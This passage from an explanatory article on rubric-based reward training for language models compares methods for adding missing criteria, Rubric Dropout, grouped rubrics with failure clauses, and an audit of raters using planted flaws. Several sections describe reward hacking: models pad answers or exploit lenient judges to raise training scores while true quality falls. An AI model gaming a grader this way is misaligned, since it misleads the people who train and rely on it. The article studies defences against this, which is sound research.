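where E is the weighted score on the criteria in the rubric and M is the weighted score on those missing from it. Training uses only E. The researchers show that the resulting error in each update can be no larger than A × W, where W is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs, and A depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 6 and the method finds some with a weight of 4, the limit falls by two thirds. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit. A missing criterion that every answer meets, for instance, does no harm because it wouldn't change which answers do best. The argument also assumes that the new criteria are right, so it gives no protection against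 bad ones.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with human-written rubrics, both alone and with various additions. The first three columns below come from training on general questions, and the last from training on expert science and mathematics questions. All figures are percentages.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
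|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With new criteria from pairs (original model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| With new criteria from pairs (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

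Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did better than the human-written rubric alone in every column, and better than criteria drawn from single answers. Comparing two answers can help a model notice a fault that it would have to identify unaided if it saw only one.

The gains are much smaller after adjusting for answer length. Training with the human-written rubric raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points before the adjustment, but the adjusted win rate stayed about the same. Criteria from pairs added another 7.6 to 8.6 points before the adjustment and only 2.4 to 3.5 after it. So the new criteria probably improved the answers, but by less than the unadjusted gain.

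The method can catch flaws that the list leaves out, but only if the two answers differ. If both recommend aspirin, the comparison shows no difference on that point, and the instructions forbid o3-mini from adding criteria based on its own knowledge. Comparing each version with the one from the previous step could also hide a fault that grows slowly, since each version would be only slightly worse than the last.

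New criteria can also make a rubric worse. One sample question asks for an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal, and for the hazards. The human-written rubric has 20 criteria, and comparison with the original model added 13. One addition requires a concise answer, but most require more content, such as monitoring procedures, purification and advice on larger-scale production. A model could satisfy several of these with a sentence each, so they may encourage the padding that the method is supposed to prevent. The sample also lists criteria for this question about a protein in neurons. That may be a mistake in preparing the figure, but if training used these criteria, it penalised good chemistry answers for not discussing neurons.

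Longer lists take more time to apply. The human-written rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria for general questions and 18.0 for expert ones, so adding eight criteria is a large increase. At some point criteria have to be dropped, and Karkehabadi's experiment shows how badly a simple program can choose which ones to keep.

Fan and Yoon are more cautious about revising criteria during training, because criteria based on a model's answers may drift towards whatever the model already does. They accept a revision only if it keeps the original requirement and improves agreement with reference judgments on cases set aside for testing. This guards against drift, but it limits them to clarifying the wording, so revisions can't add criteria the list leaves out.

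The Allen Institute for AI used a related method, called evolving rubrics, to train DR Tulu, an open model that searches for sources and writes long research answers. The criteria change along with the model and can draw on information the model finds in its searches. This should help when a question depends on facts that the original rubric's author didn't know. An error that appears in every answer would still be hard to find by comparing answers.

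### Remedies for lenient judges and easy points

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the rubric at each training step, usually 30% to 50%, but keeps at least three criteria. All the model's answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to seem well organised, then earns credit only on the steps that include that criterion.

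To measure the effect, the researchers had the training judge and a stronger judge grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. In ordinary training of an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score averaged 30.1% over steps 400 to 600, compared with 28.2% in ordinary training. For science questions the figures were 57.4% and 50.4%. But the peak scores in medicine were nearly the same, at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without. Dropout mainly slowed the later decline, so a team that could afford the stronger judge might do almost as well by stopping ordinary training at the peak.

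Near-duplicate criteria make random dropout less effective. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation and the program drops each independently with a probability of 50%, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time. Block dropout gave better results in both subjects at every model size.

Dropout is meant to keep a model from exploiting a lenient judge, and it can't supply a missing criterion. If the full rubric has no criterion against aspirin, no part of it does either, so the aspirin answer gets full marks at every step. Dropping too many criteria can also create new gaps. With 60% of them dropped, the medical score fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

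*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method for a different problem, in which easy points make up for a missed decision. A model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In an urgent medical case, the stages are ruling out danger, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

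Suppose a group has three criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to earn the group's credit. The model gets the referral decision right 20% of the time and meets each of the two easy criteria 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the answer earns credit with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%. Meeting one of the easy criteria every time would raise this to 18%, while always getting the referral right would raise it to 81%. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, a correct referral would add the same amount to the score as meeting an easy criterion.

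Each group also has a "failure clause", which describes a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This clause does address omission, because it can cover faults that the original criteria left out. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer hardly changed the ordinary reward but lowered the new one by 5.8 points.

After medical training with grouped rubrics, the smaller model scored 36.8 on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, compared with 26.0 with the weighted sum. Without failure clauses it scored 34.5, a difference that could be variation between training runs. The untrained model had scored 54.1, so most of the damage remained. Credit still adds up across groups, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Grouping can also be too strict where breadth is the aim. On ResearchQA, which tests long answers to research questions, grouped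 rubrics did slightly worse than the weighted sum.

### An audit with planted flaws

A grading team can test whether its list narrows graders' attention by planting errors that the list doesn't cover. For medical answers, a clinician might collect 255 sound answers and plant one serious error in each of 170, either a false statement or a missing warning. A second clinician would then confirm that each planted error matters and that the other 85 answers, some of them unconventional, are sound.

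For each flawed answer, the team prepares two lists of the same length, only one of which has a criterion for the flaw. Three randomly assigned raters then grade the answer: one with the list that covers the flaw, one with the list that doesn't, and one with no list. Raters in all three groups also grade the sound answers. No rater sees the same answer twice. This makes 765 gradings, or about 128 hours of work at ten minutes each.

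After a rater grades an answer, the software hides it and prompts the rater to say whether anything was wrong that the scores don't reflect. A flaw counts as detected if the rater identifies it on the form or in reply to this prompt, and the team records separately whether it affected the score. Whoever decides if a comment matches the planted flaw shouldn't know which group the rater was in. Raters will soon expect the prompt and may read more widely because of it, so the audit could understate how much the checklist narrows their attention.

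The number 170 comes from the standard calculation for comparing two proportions. Suppose raters without a list detect 50% of the flaws and those with a list that doesn't cover them detect 35%. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 166

flawed answers. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of success. Halving the difference, to a fall from 50% to 42.5%, would raise the requirement to about 690.

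The calculation assumes that the results are independent, but results from the same rater are correlated because a careless rater will miss many flaws. If each rater grades 17 flawed answers and this correlation is 0.05, the required sample rises by a factor of 1 + 16 × 0.05 = 1.8, to about 300 per group. Using more raters with fewer answers each reduces this increase. A judge model is much cheaper to audit, but the audit still requires 170 different answers, because grading one answer 170 times shows only how the judge treats that answer.

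The results suggest different changes:

| Result for flaws the list doesn't cover | What to change |
|---|---|
| Raters with and without the list both miss most of them | Use better-qualified raters, give them reference material or add criteria, because a new form is unlikely to help |
| Raters with the list detect clearly fewer | Add a free reading before the list, or a second rater who has no list |
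| Raters with the list mention them afterwards but their scores don't change | Add an open item, and let a confirmed serious flaw cap the score |
| Raters with the list detect about as many | Keep the form and look for missing criteria by attacking the list |

If unconventional but sound answers score lower with a list than without one, the criteria need rewording to accept any valid method. If an open item produces many complaints about sound answers, a second grader should confirm each complaint before it counts.

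With 170 answers per group, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a result of "no difference" could easily miss a moderate loss.

The list may be worth keeping even if it clearly reduces detection of unlisted flaws. Clinicians could read a sample of ordinary answers without the list, write down every flaw they find, and count how many the list covers. If it covers 140 of 200, the unlisted share is about 30%. With the invented detection rates from the beginning, the list would still improve overall detection by 20 − 35 × 0.3 = 9.5 points, provided the unlisted flaws are no more serious than the listed ones. The team would do better to keep the list, add a free reading, and repeat the audit with new flaws, since the raters may remember the old ones.
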